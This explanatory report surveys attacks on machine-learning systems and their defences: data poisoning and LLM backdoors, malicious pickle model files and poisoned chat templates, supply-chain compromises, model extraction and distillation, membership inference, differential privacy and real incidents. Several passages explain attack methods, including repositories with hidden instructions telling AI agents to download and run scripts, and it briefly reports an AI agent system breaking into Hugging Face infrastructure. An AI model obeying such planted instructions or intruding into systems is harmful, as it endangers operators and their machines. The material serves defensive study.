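Some people poison data to protest against companies that train on their work without permission. The best-known tool is Nightshade, from the University of Chicago. It slightly alters artists' pictures so that a model trained on them draws, for example, cats when asked for dogs. In its inventors' tests, fewer than 100 altered images could spoil an image generator's response to one prompt. In January 2026, a group calling itself Poison Fountain began asking website owners to feed faulty material to the programs that collect training data.

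There is no public evidence that such a campaign has damaged a commercial model. Protesters who want to make models worse in general need more poisoned data than attackers with other aims. A few hundred documents may be enough to plant a backdoor, but it does nothing until someone uses the trigger. Developers can also filter out poisoned material. Other researchers have built LightShed, a program that detects and removes Nightshade's changes. Nightshade may still serve its purpose if it makes unlicensed pictures more expensive to use than licensed ones.

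### Checking where data came from

To stop the expired-domain attack, a dataset's publisher can include a cryptographic hash for each image, a checksum that an attacker can't feasibly reproduce with a different file. Users then discard any image whose hash doesn't match. Six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied now include these hashes.

Hash checks also reject images that have changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, probably almost all of them harmless. Carlini and colleagues suggested holding back each copy of Wikipedia while editors remove vandalism. Extending the delay from five minutes to a day would let editors remove 90% of bad edits instead of 50%.

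Hashes can't protect the fraud detector from the thief's 300 payments, because nobody altered those payments after the bank recorded them. The bank can instead limit how many training records come from any one card or new shop. This reduces a thief's influence, but it also discards legitimate payments from frequent customers.

### Filtering out unusual records

Poisoned records often have something in common that sets them apart inside the model. One well-known filter, spectral signatures, uses this:

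1. Train a model and save its internal representation of every record with a given label.
2. Find the direction in which these representations vary most.
3. Remove the records that lie furthest along it, then train again.

A small number of planted records may not affect that direction. If a share ε of the records lies *d* standard deviations from the rest, it adds about ε*d*² to the variance, compared with 1 from the ordinary records. For 300 planted records among 30 million to add as much as the ordinary ones, *d* would have to be about 316. If the same 300 were among 10,000 payments to one type of shop, a *d* of about 6 would be enough, but the bank would need to examine the right group.

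Filtering also removes useful data. If the bank discarded the strangest 0.1% of its payments, it would lose 30,000 records, at least 99% of them not poisoned. These would include unusual customers and new kinds of fraud, which the detector most needs to learn. Khaddaj and colleagues argued that a filter can't distinguish planted patterns from natural ones without further assumptions.

Text filters have the same problem. Hu and colleagues note that their poisoned documents can read like ordinary prose, with no odd strings or chat transcripts for a filter to find. A filter also has to catch nearly all of them. If 250 documents are enough for an attack and an attacker plants 5,000, a filter that removes 95% of them still leaves enough for the attack to work.

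### Repairing or searching a finished model

If poisoned data gets past the filters, developers can try to clean the model itself. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes two common methods, further training on clean data and fine-pruning, which combines that training with removing parts of the network. Fine-pruning targets parts that stay inactive on clean inputs, because they may exist only to respond to the trigger. It fails if the backdoor shares parts with normal behaviour, and removing those parts reduces accuracy. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, clean training alone did not remove the backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that cleaning inputs during use and trying to make the model unlearn the backdoor offer very little protection against some backdoors planted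 during fine-tuning.

Another approach is to search the model for a trigger. Microsoft built a scanner based on the finding that backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious strings and tests each one. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much more predictable. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and says it works with few false alarms.

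The scanner needs the model file, so customers who only rent access can't use it. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss other backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic assumption on a backdoor triggered by a topic (obsessive talk about Harry Potter). Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it.

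Because none of these methods is reliable, Hu and colleagues recommend controlling what an agent can do, for example by requiring a person to approve risky commands. The bank could similarly require confirmation of every payment above a certain amount, whatever score the detector gives it.

### Training on separate parts of the data

One defence comes with a proof. Levine and Feizi proposed it in 2020 under the name deep partition aggregation:

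1. Assign each record to one of 1,000 groups by a fixed rule that looks only at that record.
2. Train a separate submodel on each group.
3. Let the submodels vote on each new case.

A planted record enters only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 620 submodels vote "legitimate" and 380 vote "fraudulent". If an attacker changed 119 votes, the result would still be 501 to 499, so 119 poisoned records can't overturn it, whatever they contain, but 120 could force a tie. The vote would have to be at least 801 to 199 to withstand the thief's 300 records.

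The guarantee requires training each submodel on much less data. A month's payments include 30,000 frauds, so each submodel would learn from only about 30 and would probably miss many frauds that a single model catches. With 100 groups, each would have about 300 frauds, but even a unanimous vote would withstand only 49 poisoned records. The method is impractical for large language models because a model trained on a thousandth of the text would be much worse than one trained on all of it.

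The bank can further limit the thief's influence by putting all payments from the same card in the same group. If the thief used 20 cards for his 300 payments, he could then change at most 20 votes. This limit holds only if a payment on one card doesn't affect the data recorded for other cards, as it would if the detector used each shop's average payment.

### Repeated attempts through retraining

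Each monthly retraining gives the thief another chance. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, he has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. He can also test each new model with a small purchase and adjust his next batch of records, although he has to wait 60 to 90 days to see each batch's effect.

How long planted records remain useful to the thief depends on how the bank retrains. If it uses only the latest month of labelled payments, the records drop out after one version and the thief has to plant more. If it uses the past year, the same 300 records influence 12 versions, and the backdoor may still work even though they make up only 0.00008% of the year's payments. If each version starts from the previous one's parameters, the backdoor can remain after the records have left the training data.

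A patient attacker can also do damage in steps small enough to pass each check. Suppose the bank accepts a new model if its recall is no more than one percentage point below the current one's. If an attacker lowers recall by half a point a month, every new model passes, but after a year recall is six points lower. The bank should also compare each new model with a much older one, using a test set whose labels its own investigators have confirmed, because poisoned test labels could make the worse model look better.

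Rolling back removes a backdoor only if the older version predates the planted records. The bank therefore needs to keep the date and source of every training record, so that it can work out which versions used the planted records, delete those records and train again.

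## Tampered models, stolen models and leaked data

The thief in the previous example needed 300 payments and a retraining to push the weight of his order code down to −8, but someone who can edit the model file can write −8 into it directly. This is called model poisoning, and it is a particular risk for operators who download a model that strangers trained. The download can also contain ordinary malware, which attacks the operator's computer rather than the model's answers.

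### Code that runs when a model loads

Developers save many models with pickle, Python's built-in tool for storing objects in files. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out when it loads the file. One instruction can import almost any function by name, and another can call that function. A legitimate model file uses these instructions to rebuild a matrix of weights from stored numbers. An attacker can instead use them to call a function that runs operating-system commands, and the attacker's command then runs while the file loads, before the model makes any predictions.

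*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025, 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, still contained pickle files. One usual defence is to scan files for forbidden functions, but the researchers got two malicious models past leading scanners. The other is to use a restricted loader, which allows only a short list of functions. The standard restricted loader blocked at least one model in 15% of the pickle-only repositories they sampled, so some software libraries switch it off.

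PickleBall is a tool that analyzes a library's source code to identify which functions its models need, then blocks the rest. In its developers' tests, it loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and stopped all 84 malicious ones. An attacker might still find a way to misuse a permitted function.

A safer format such as safetensors stores only the weights, which leaves nothing to execute. But the user still needs code that defines the network, and *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) points out that this moves the problem to the source of that code. The researchers also found six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, two tools that load complete models and advertise protection against hostile files. Each flaw let a file run an attacker's code.

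Even a perfect weights-only format stops just one of the ways to tamper with a model:

| Where the attack is | Example | Does a weights-only file stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loading instructions | The file runs a system command | Yes |
| Separate scripts | A setup program installs malware | No |
| Chat template, the text that surrounds each message to a language model | A hidden instruction accompanies every question | No |
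| Weights | A trigger makes the model approve a payment | No |

A backdoor in the weights consists of ordinary numbers, so the loader will not reject it. Operators have to rely on the imperfect searches described in the previous section or limit what the model can do.

### Malicious models and packages in 2025 and 2026

Counts of dangerous models vary widely depending on what people count. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face as of April 2025. These are a scanner's warnings, and many may be harmless. Kellas and colleagues describe one popular model that triggered such a warning but proved safe when they checked it by hand. Digregorio and colleagues cite a study that found 91 malicious models in three months of monitoring the site.

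Download figures are unreliable too. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and included a script that installed password-stealing malware. The number of people who ran the script is unknown. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) gives more than 200,000 downloads, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, the count reached 244,000 in under 18 hours and was almost certainly inflated to make the repository look trustworthy.

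In a case from November 2026, attackers attached a Windows program to the end of two language-model files, after the weights, where the software that runs such models doesn't look. They changed the chat template so that every reply began with a command that would extract and start the program. The Russian news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) explains that chatting with the model did no harm unless the user ran the command. Three other repositories contained hidden instructions for AI agents to download and run a script themselves.

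These five repositories were downloaded 2,807 times before Hugging Face removed them, according to the Hong Kong journalist 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*. The attackers first published clean files to attract users and changed the template only on November 26, so many of the downloads may have been harmless. But a user who checked the first version and then accepted updates automatically would have received the malicious one.

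An operator can also be exposed without downloading any model. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that connects programs to language models. LiteLLM is usually downloaded more than 95 million times a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026). The malware stole credentials and tried to spread to other machines. Installing the second version was enough to trigger it, as Willison explained in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (2026).

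The package index blocked the malicious versions of LiteLLM within hours. But the package has 95 million downloads a month, or about 130,000 an hour, so even a short exposure could have affected many machines, although automated systems often download the same package repeatedly and many are set to download an older version. *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the attackers probably got in through a breach of Trivy, a tool developers use to scan software for vulnerabilities.

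In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, but the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

### What signatures and inventories prove

To sign a model, its publisher calculates a hash of the file and transforms the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file hasn't changed since someone with the secret key signed it. This check would detect a file that an intruder had altered on a download site, but not a backdoor that was already there when the publisher signed it. An attacker who controls the publisher's release system can also get malware signed.

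An inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists every component of a system with its version and source, but it doesn't show whether the components are safe. It is most useful after a discovery like the one in March 2026, when an operator needs to know within minutes whether any server has the bad version of LiteLLM. The inventory must include components installed by other components, because many users of a package never chose it.

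The bank can combine these measures by accepting only files whose hashes match the version it tested and opening new files on an isolated machine. That machine has no passwords or internet connection, so malware that runs there has little to steal.

### Poisoned updates in shared training

In federated learning, several organisations train one model without sharing their data. Suppose 100 banks each calculate a change to a fraud detector's parameters, and a server applies the average. When the model is almost finished, the 99 honest banks send changes close to zero. An attacker who controls the other bank and wants to lower one weight by 8 can send −800, because the average will be about −8.

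The server can cap the size of each change. With a cap of 1, the attacker could lower the weight by only 0.01 per round and would need 800 rounds. The server can also discard changes that look unusual, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers can design their changes to pass such tests. They also report that most backdoors planted this way fade if the compromised participants stop taking part regularly. To make the whole model worse, an attacker usually has to control a large share of the participants.

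### Copying a model through its answers

A customer who can only send queries may be able to work out a model's parameters. A linear model with *d* inputs has *d* weights and one constant, so *d* + 1 exact scores are enough to solve for them, as long as no query is redundant.

Take the earlier detector, in which *z* starts at −5 and rises by 0.002 per dollar. An attacker who doesn't know these numbers asks for two fraud probabilities, *p*, and converts each back into a score with *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

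| Amount | Fraud probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.67% | −5 |
| $1,000 | 4.74% | −3 |

The first score is the constant. Dividing the difference of 2 between the scores by $1,000 gives the weight, 0.002. If the bank rounded its probabilities to 1% and 5%, the attacker would calculate a weight of 0.00165, but more queries would improve the estimate. A thief at a till sees only whether a payment goes through. With about ten queries, he could still search a range of $1,000 and find the amount at which the decision changes to within a dollar.

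Neural networks are much harder to copy exactly. Vassilev and colleagues cite proofs that exact extraction is impossible in general, and that even finding a model with identical behaviour can take an impractical amount of computation. These proofs don't rule out partial copies or copies that usually give the same output as the original.

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of some commercial language models. This layer multiplies an internal list of numbers by a fixed matrix to produce a logit for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens. If the internal list has 2,048 numbers, every set of logits is a mixture of the same 2,048 matrix columns, so once an attacker has 2,048 independent sets, every further set is a combination of those. The attacker can therefore find the size of the internal list by counting the independent sets, and can use the sets to recover the matrix, apart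 from an unknown choice of coordinates.

The researchers recovered this matrix for two older OpenAI models for under $20, and estimated that recovering it for GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. They used a setting that let customers raise the logits of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google later restricted that setting. The matrix is only one layer of the model, so it isn't enough to run a copy.

### Distillation on a large scale

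A developer can gain a model's abilities without its parameters through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute in 2026 was about distilling someone else's model without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. A single request usually looked harmless, but Anthropic says it could identify the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts repeated similar requests, all aimed at abilities such as programming. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic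 to that model within 24 hours.

Other companies made similar complaints. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of distilling its models through 28.8 million interactions between April 22 and June 5. Business Standard's *Anthropic-Alibaba dispute puts AI distillation under spotlight* reports that Alibaba denies wrongdoing and that nobody has independently verified the claim.

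In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation of US AI companies' models and called distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). China has rejected such claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

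The evidence for heavy use of fraudulent accounts is fairly specific, but it comes from the accusers, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved the student models. The agencies' account lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so the list could be right only for later versions. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes critics who object that the American companies are themselves accused of training on other people's work without permission.

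Suppliers can block suspicious accounts, but Tom's Hardware points out that a company trying to copy a model can also buy records of other customers' genuine conversations. The three agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. An honest customer whom the supplier wrongly suspected would then get worse answers with no error message, and would have trouble telling this from a serving fault.

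### Preparing an attack offline

Stealing a model also makes it easier to evade. In the earlier example, the thief's attack on the fraud detector took 500 attempts, and he lost about 400 cards. With a copy of the model, he can make those attempts on his own computer and use a real card only for a payment that gets past the copy. If half of those payments also get past the bank's detector, he loses about one card per success.

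The bank would also lose its warning, because it might notice 500 similar attempts but would have little chance of noticing two. A perfect copy, such as a stolen model file, gives a black-box attacker white-box access. An imperfect copy works like the substitute models described earlier. Monthly retraining makes a copy less accurate, but successive versions train on much of the same data and probably share many weaknesses.

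The bank can make copying harder by returning only a decision and limiting the number of queries. Vassilev and colleagues warn that well-resourced attackers can get around such limits. If the bank builds its detector on a public model, an attacker can download that model without sending any queries.

### Finding out who was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Knowing this can be harmful in itself. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals that they have the disease.

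Training reduces a model's loss on its training data, so in the simplest version the attacker guesses that a record was included if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. This often fails because an easy record has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it.

LiRA, a stronger attack, accounts for how hard each record is to classify. The attacker trains several similar models, some with the record and some without. Suppose the logit for the record's true label averages 4 in models trained with the record and 2 in those trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. If the target model gives 3.9, that result is about 1,300 times as likely if the record was included as if it was not. The attack needs suitable data and a lot of training, so it is more practical against small models.

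Average accuracy is a poor measure of the danger. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 people were in a hospital's training data, and compare two invented attacks:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Members identified | 600 (60%) | 100 (10%) |
| Others wrongly identified | 399,600 (40%) | 100 (0.01%) |
| Accuracy, averaged over the two groups | 60% | 55% |
| Share of identifications that are right | 0.15% | 50% |

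Attack A has the better average but reveals almost nothing about anyone, while Attack B exposes 100 people with even odds. Researchers therefore report the share of members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or less.

Model inversion tries to reconstruct what the training data looked like. As in evasion, the attacker adjusts an input, but aims to make the model very confident that the input belongs to a chosen class. For a face-recognition model with one class per person, the result can resemble that person. If a class contains many different people, the attacker gets a typical example rather than anyone's photograph. Other attacks can recover actual training records, though some require the attacker to know the model's parameters or all the other records.

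A developer can't always prevent this by stopping the model from memorising. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical work in which memorising some labels is necessary for nearly the best possible accuracy. This is plausible for rare kinds of fraud, where the model may have only one or two examples to learn from.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

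P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) in S) + δ

A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ allows a small probability that the main limit fails. The definition also limits membership inference:

share of members found ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.01% can find at most about 0.03% of members. This rules out Attack B but not Attack A, which does much less harm.

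The most common training method with this guarantee, DP-SGD, changes each training step:

1. Calculate a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
2. Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed limit.
3. Add up the gradients, add random noise and update the parameters.

The limit stops any one record from having a large effect, and the noise hides the effect that remains. Both make the model less accurate, and accuracy tends to drop most on rare cases. The reason is easier to see with a published count. For ε = 0.1, a bank can add noise with an average size of 10, which hardly matters for 30,000 frauds a month but makes a count of 5 frauds at one shop useless.

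The guarantee also weakens when one person has many records. If ε is 0.1 for each payment, it is 3 for a customer with 30 payments. To protect customers rather than payments, the bank would need to limit each customer's total effect.

Organisations often choose a large ε to keep their results useful. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release, and e^19.61 is about 330 million, so the formula permits nearly perfect membership inference. The formula covers the worst case, so the real leakage may be far smaller. Vassilev and colleagues recommend testing for leakage by planting artificial records and checking whether an attack can detect them. Such a test can reveal a leak, but a better attack might still find more.

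Differential privacy protects individual records but doesn't prevent model extraction. It also doesn't hide general facts about the training data, such as the share of customers from one region.

### Inputs that exhaust computing time

An attacker can also choose queries that take a long time to process. Some unusual strings split into many more tokens than ordinary text of the same length, and each extra token adds to a language model's computation. A short request can also lead to a very long answer. In experiments with such "sponge examples", Shumailov and colleagues raised the energy use of vision and language models by a factor of 10 to 200.

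A few slow requests can overload a busy service. Suppose a service has ten processors, each request takes 0.1 seconds of processor time, and 60 requests arrive every second. The requests need 6 of the 10 seconds of processor time available each second. If an attacker adds one request per second that takes 5 seconds, the requests need 11 seconds, more than the service has, and the queue grows without limit. The attacker sends fewer than 2% of the requests, so limiting the number of requests would probably not stop the attack.

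The fraud detector does nearly the same work for every payment, which makes it harder to slow down than a chatbot. Its weak point might be calculating features, if a card with 100,000 tiny payments took far longer to look up than a normal one. A thief could use such a card to make the detector miss its deadline, so that the bank fell back on fixed rules he already knew how to satisfy. The bank can prevent most of this by capping the history it reads, the time it spends on each payment and the total computing time each customer can use.

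## Attacks in the field and how operators respond

A bank with a limited security budget needs to know which of these attacks criminals use. Public records of real attacks are sparse, and most of the attacks they describe are simpler than the ones in research papers.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients. They then got data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords). In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 pages, which went to experts for review. The vast majority simply looked different from anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers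 found decades-old tricks.

This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The sample contained only pages the detector was unsure about, so it could miss gradient attacks that made the detector confidently wrong. An incident database also includes only attacks that somebody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't yet prove their claim. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still reports no concrete evidence of gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese.

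Such attacks are likely to be rare. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each mixing machine learning with other techniques, and a spammer has to get past every layer. The first layers block attacks that need many queries, and the final decision isn't instantaneous, so the spammer learns little from each attempt. Methods that take less effort also work. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

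An attacker without access to a model's gradients can still search systematically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best. Gradient attacks may also become cheaper now that AI agents can write the code for a few dollars, though the attacker still needs a model to run it on.

### What surveys and case collections can show

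Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but their descriptions supported a much lower figure:

| What they described | People |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Attacks unrelated to machine learning, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
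| Too little to classify | 9 |

Even the first two rows are uncertain. Two of the three evasion reports concerned image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The third concerned job applicants who spammed a recruitment system to find out what it rewarded. In the clearest poisoning report, employees of the reporting company's partner stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data because they feared that automation would replace them.

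The 3.6% figure isn't a reliable estimate for the whole industry, because the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and online communities. It could be too low if companies fail to notice attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), based on interviews with 28 organisations, found that practitioners lacked the tools to detect or respond to attacks on their models.

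MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced three grades of evidence for attack techniques. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been used in a real incident. Operators can use these grades to decide what to defend against first.

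The catalogue can't show how common attacks are. It had 33 case studies in October 2025, and EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* gives a later count of 68, but between the two counts MITRE (2026) made it easier to submit cases and began monthly releases. EC-Council describes all 68 as real-world cases, while MITRE (2024) said it drew new ones from both real attacks and realistic exercises. Nobody counts the systems that attackers left alone, and victims may prefer to keep quiet, although MITRE's scheme for sharing anonymised incidents may reduce that second problem.

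Rare attacks can still be expensive. MITRE cites losses of over $77 million from an attack on a foreign tax authority's face-recognition system. The attackers bypassed the phone's camera and fed the system video made from photographs, which didn't require computing gradients.

### Gmail, Tay and Cylance

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or not spam. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to mislead the filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Bursztein doesn't say how much spam got through as a result, so the case shows that criminals try data poisoning but not how well it works.

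He recommends capping each user's influence on the training data, running each new model in shadow mode, and releasing it only if it passes a "golden" test set of known attacks and normal messages. Laboratory results suggest that these precautions are necessary. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make another filter, SpamBayes, useless.

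Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from conversations, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Users got it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline within a day, blaming a coordinated attack. Microsoft never explained in detail how much Tay had learned from the abuse, though people often cite it as an example of data poisoning. Some of the worst posts required no learning, because they came from a function that repeated whatever a user typed after "repeat after me". A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing and had to remove it again.

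In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber bypassed a machine-learning antivirus product from Cylance. They studied its code and found that the product was unusually lenient towards a particular computer game, apparently because of a mechanism added to prevent false alarms. They copied text from the game's program file and added it to the end of malicious files, which still ran as before. The product then classified most of the several hundred files they tested as harmless.

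Cylance responded by adding checks for tampering, removing the features that were easiest to manipulate and changing the model so that a few features couldn't dominate the result. The case proves that a commercial product had the weakness, but not that criminals had used it.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It publishes more than three million articles a year on sites that are awkward for people to use, so researchers suspect it is aimed at search engines and the programs that collect training data for language models. In March 2025 the monitoring company NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

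Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. They repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions about such claims, from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the links to support a false claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim only to identify it as disinformation.

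Almost all the links appeared in answers to very specific questions that reputable sources hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because of these gaps, not because Russia has successfully manipulated them. But the two explanations overlap, since a propagandist could deliberately publish on subjects that nobody else covers. Almost all the links also came from Microsoft's Copilot, which suggests that they depended on how a chatbot searches the web. The study offers little evidence that the articles had changed any model's parameters.

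In later tests too, chatbots seldom cited Pravda itself. The German broadcaster NDR got links to it in two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. Chatbots do worse with Russian propaganda in general. InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) describes a study by the think tank Demos in which about one in six of 3,000 answers supported claims from a different Russian outlet.

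The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. It applies an 18% rate from another group's test questions to a rough estimate of 2.8 million answers. The total is reliable only if ordinary users ask similar questions, and it doesn't measure how many people believed the answers.

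### Malware and drift caused by opponents

Criminals change their malware because detectors catch it. Bursztein describes underground services that test a malicious file against every antivirus product, and others that disguise files and guarantee they will go undetected. A detector's training data therefore contains many files that criminals have already stopped using.

Researchers can hide this problem by shuffling files from different dates before they split them into training and test sets. If a new malware family appears in June, the model will have trained on most of its files before the test, but in real use it would have trained on none of them on the first day.

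Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argue that this error and an unrealistic mix of harmful and harmless files commonly inflate published results. They re-examined three detectors using 129,000 Android apps from a period of three years. Earlier papers had reported F₁ scores of up to 0.99, where F₁ combines precision and recall:

F₁ = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

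The mix matters because F₁ depends on precision. Take an invented detector that catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of harmless apps:

| Share of apps that are malware | Precision | F₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 83% | 0.87 |
| 0.1% | 4% | 0.08 |

Pendlebury and colleagues require every training file to be older than every test file, and the test set to contain a realistic share of malware. An extended version of their work, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

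*EMBER2024* (2025) provides a newer test, with data on 3.2 million files. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* reports that EMBER2024's standard detector catches 94.48% of the malware in the ordinary test set while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless files. The detector does substantially worse on a separate set of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal had initially missed. A good average can therefore hide poor performance on the files that existing products also miss. Because those files are a deliberately hard sample, the result doesn't measure how much malware a company would miss in normal use.

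### Telling drift from an attack

If the fraud detector starts missing more fraud, the bank can look for three signs that someone is deliberately evading it, though each can also have an innocent cause.

One sign of an attack is a change concentrated in the details of a payment that a thief controls, such as the amount and the shop. An attack should have less effect on the age of the account or the cardholder's earlier payments. But honest customers also choose where they shop and how much they spend, so a supermarket sale could produce the same pattern.

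Another sign of an attack is a cluster of payments that score just below the flagging threshold. Normally, about 500 payments a day score within 0.01 below it and another 500 within 0.01 above it. If the count below rises to 620 while the count above stays at 500, the increase is more than five standard deviations. Ordinary drift would usually affect both groups, because honest shoppers don't know where the threshold is. But a shop that splits large bills to avoid extra checks could also cause a cluster, and a thief who imitates supermarket shoppers may make payments that score far below the threshold and leave no cluster.

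The bank can also look for probing. A customer whose payment fails usually tries the same amount again, while a thief searching for the limit might try $500, $250, $375 and $312. A patient thief can make this pattern harder to spot by spreading the attempts over many cards and weeks. Sometimes people probe openly. One respondent in Grosse and colleagues' study had seen users test comments against a spam filter and share what they learned.

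The bank may still be unsure after combining these signs. Suppose one in 20 unexplained drops in recall comes from an attack on the model, and one sign appears in 60% of attacks and 10% of the other drops. Seeing that sign raises the probability of an attack from 5% to 24%. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise it to 65%, but real signs often share a cause, so the true figure would probably be lower.

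Poisoning is just as hard to identify. Another of Grosse and colleagues' respondents described a malware detector that got worse after retraining, as if someone had poisoned it. In fact, a badly configured filter had let one family of malware that had become very common distort the training data.

### Responding to a suspected attack

The bank can act before it settles the question, because the first steps are useful in either case. Bursztein advises operators to prepare and test these steps in advance, including a way to pause the system and a list of people to call. In the supermarket example, thieves make 200 extra small purchases a day that the detector misses. Texting 500 cardholders a day should reveal about 16 of these frauds within three days.

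**Limiting queries and feedback.** The bank can stop telling shops whether a payment failed because of suspected fraud or insufficient funds, since a thief can learn from the difference. It can also allow only three attempts per card per day, so that a ten-step search for the detector's threshold takes four days or four cards. Bursztein warns that such limits encourage criminals to buy more accounts. A more elaborate defence rejects queries that resemble earlier ones, but *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports that attackers can get around it. Rejecting queries still helps because a flagged query hurts an attacker more than one that passes, as Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramer point out in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023).

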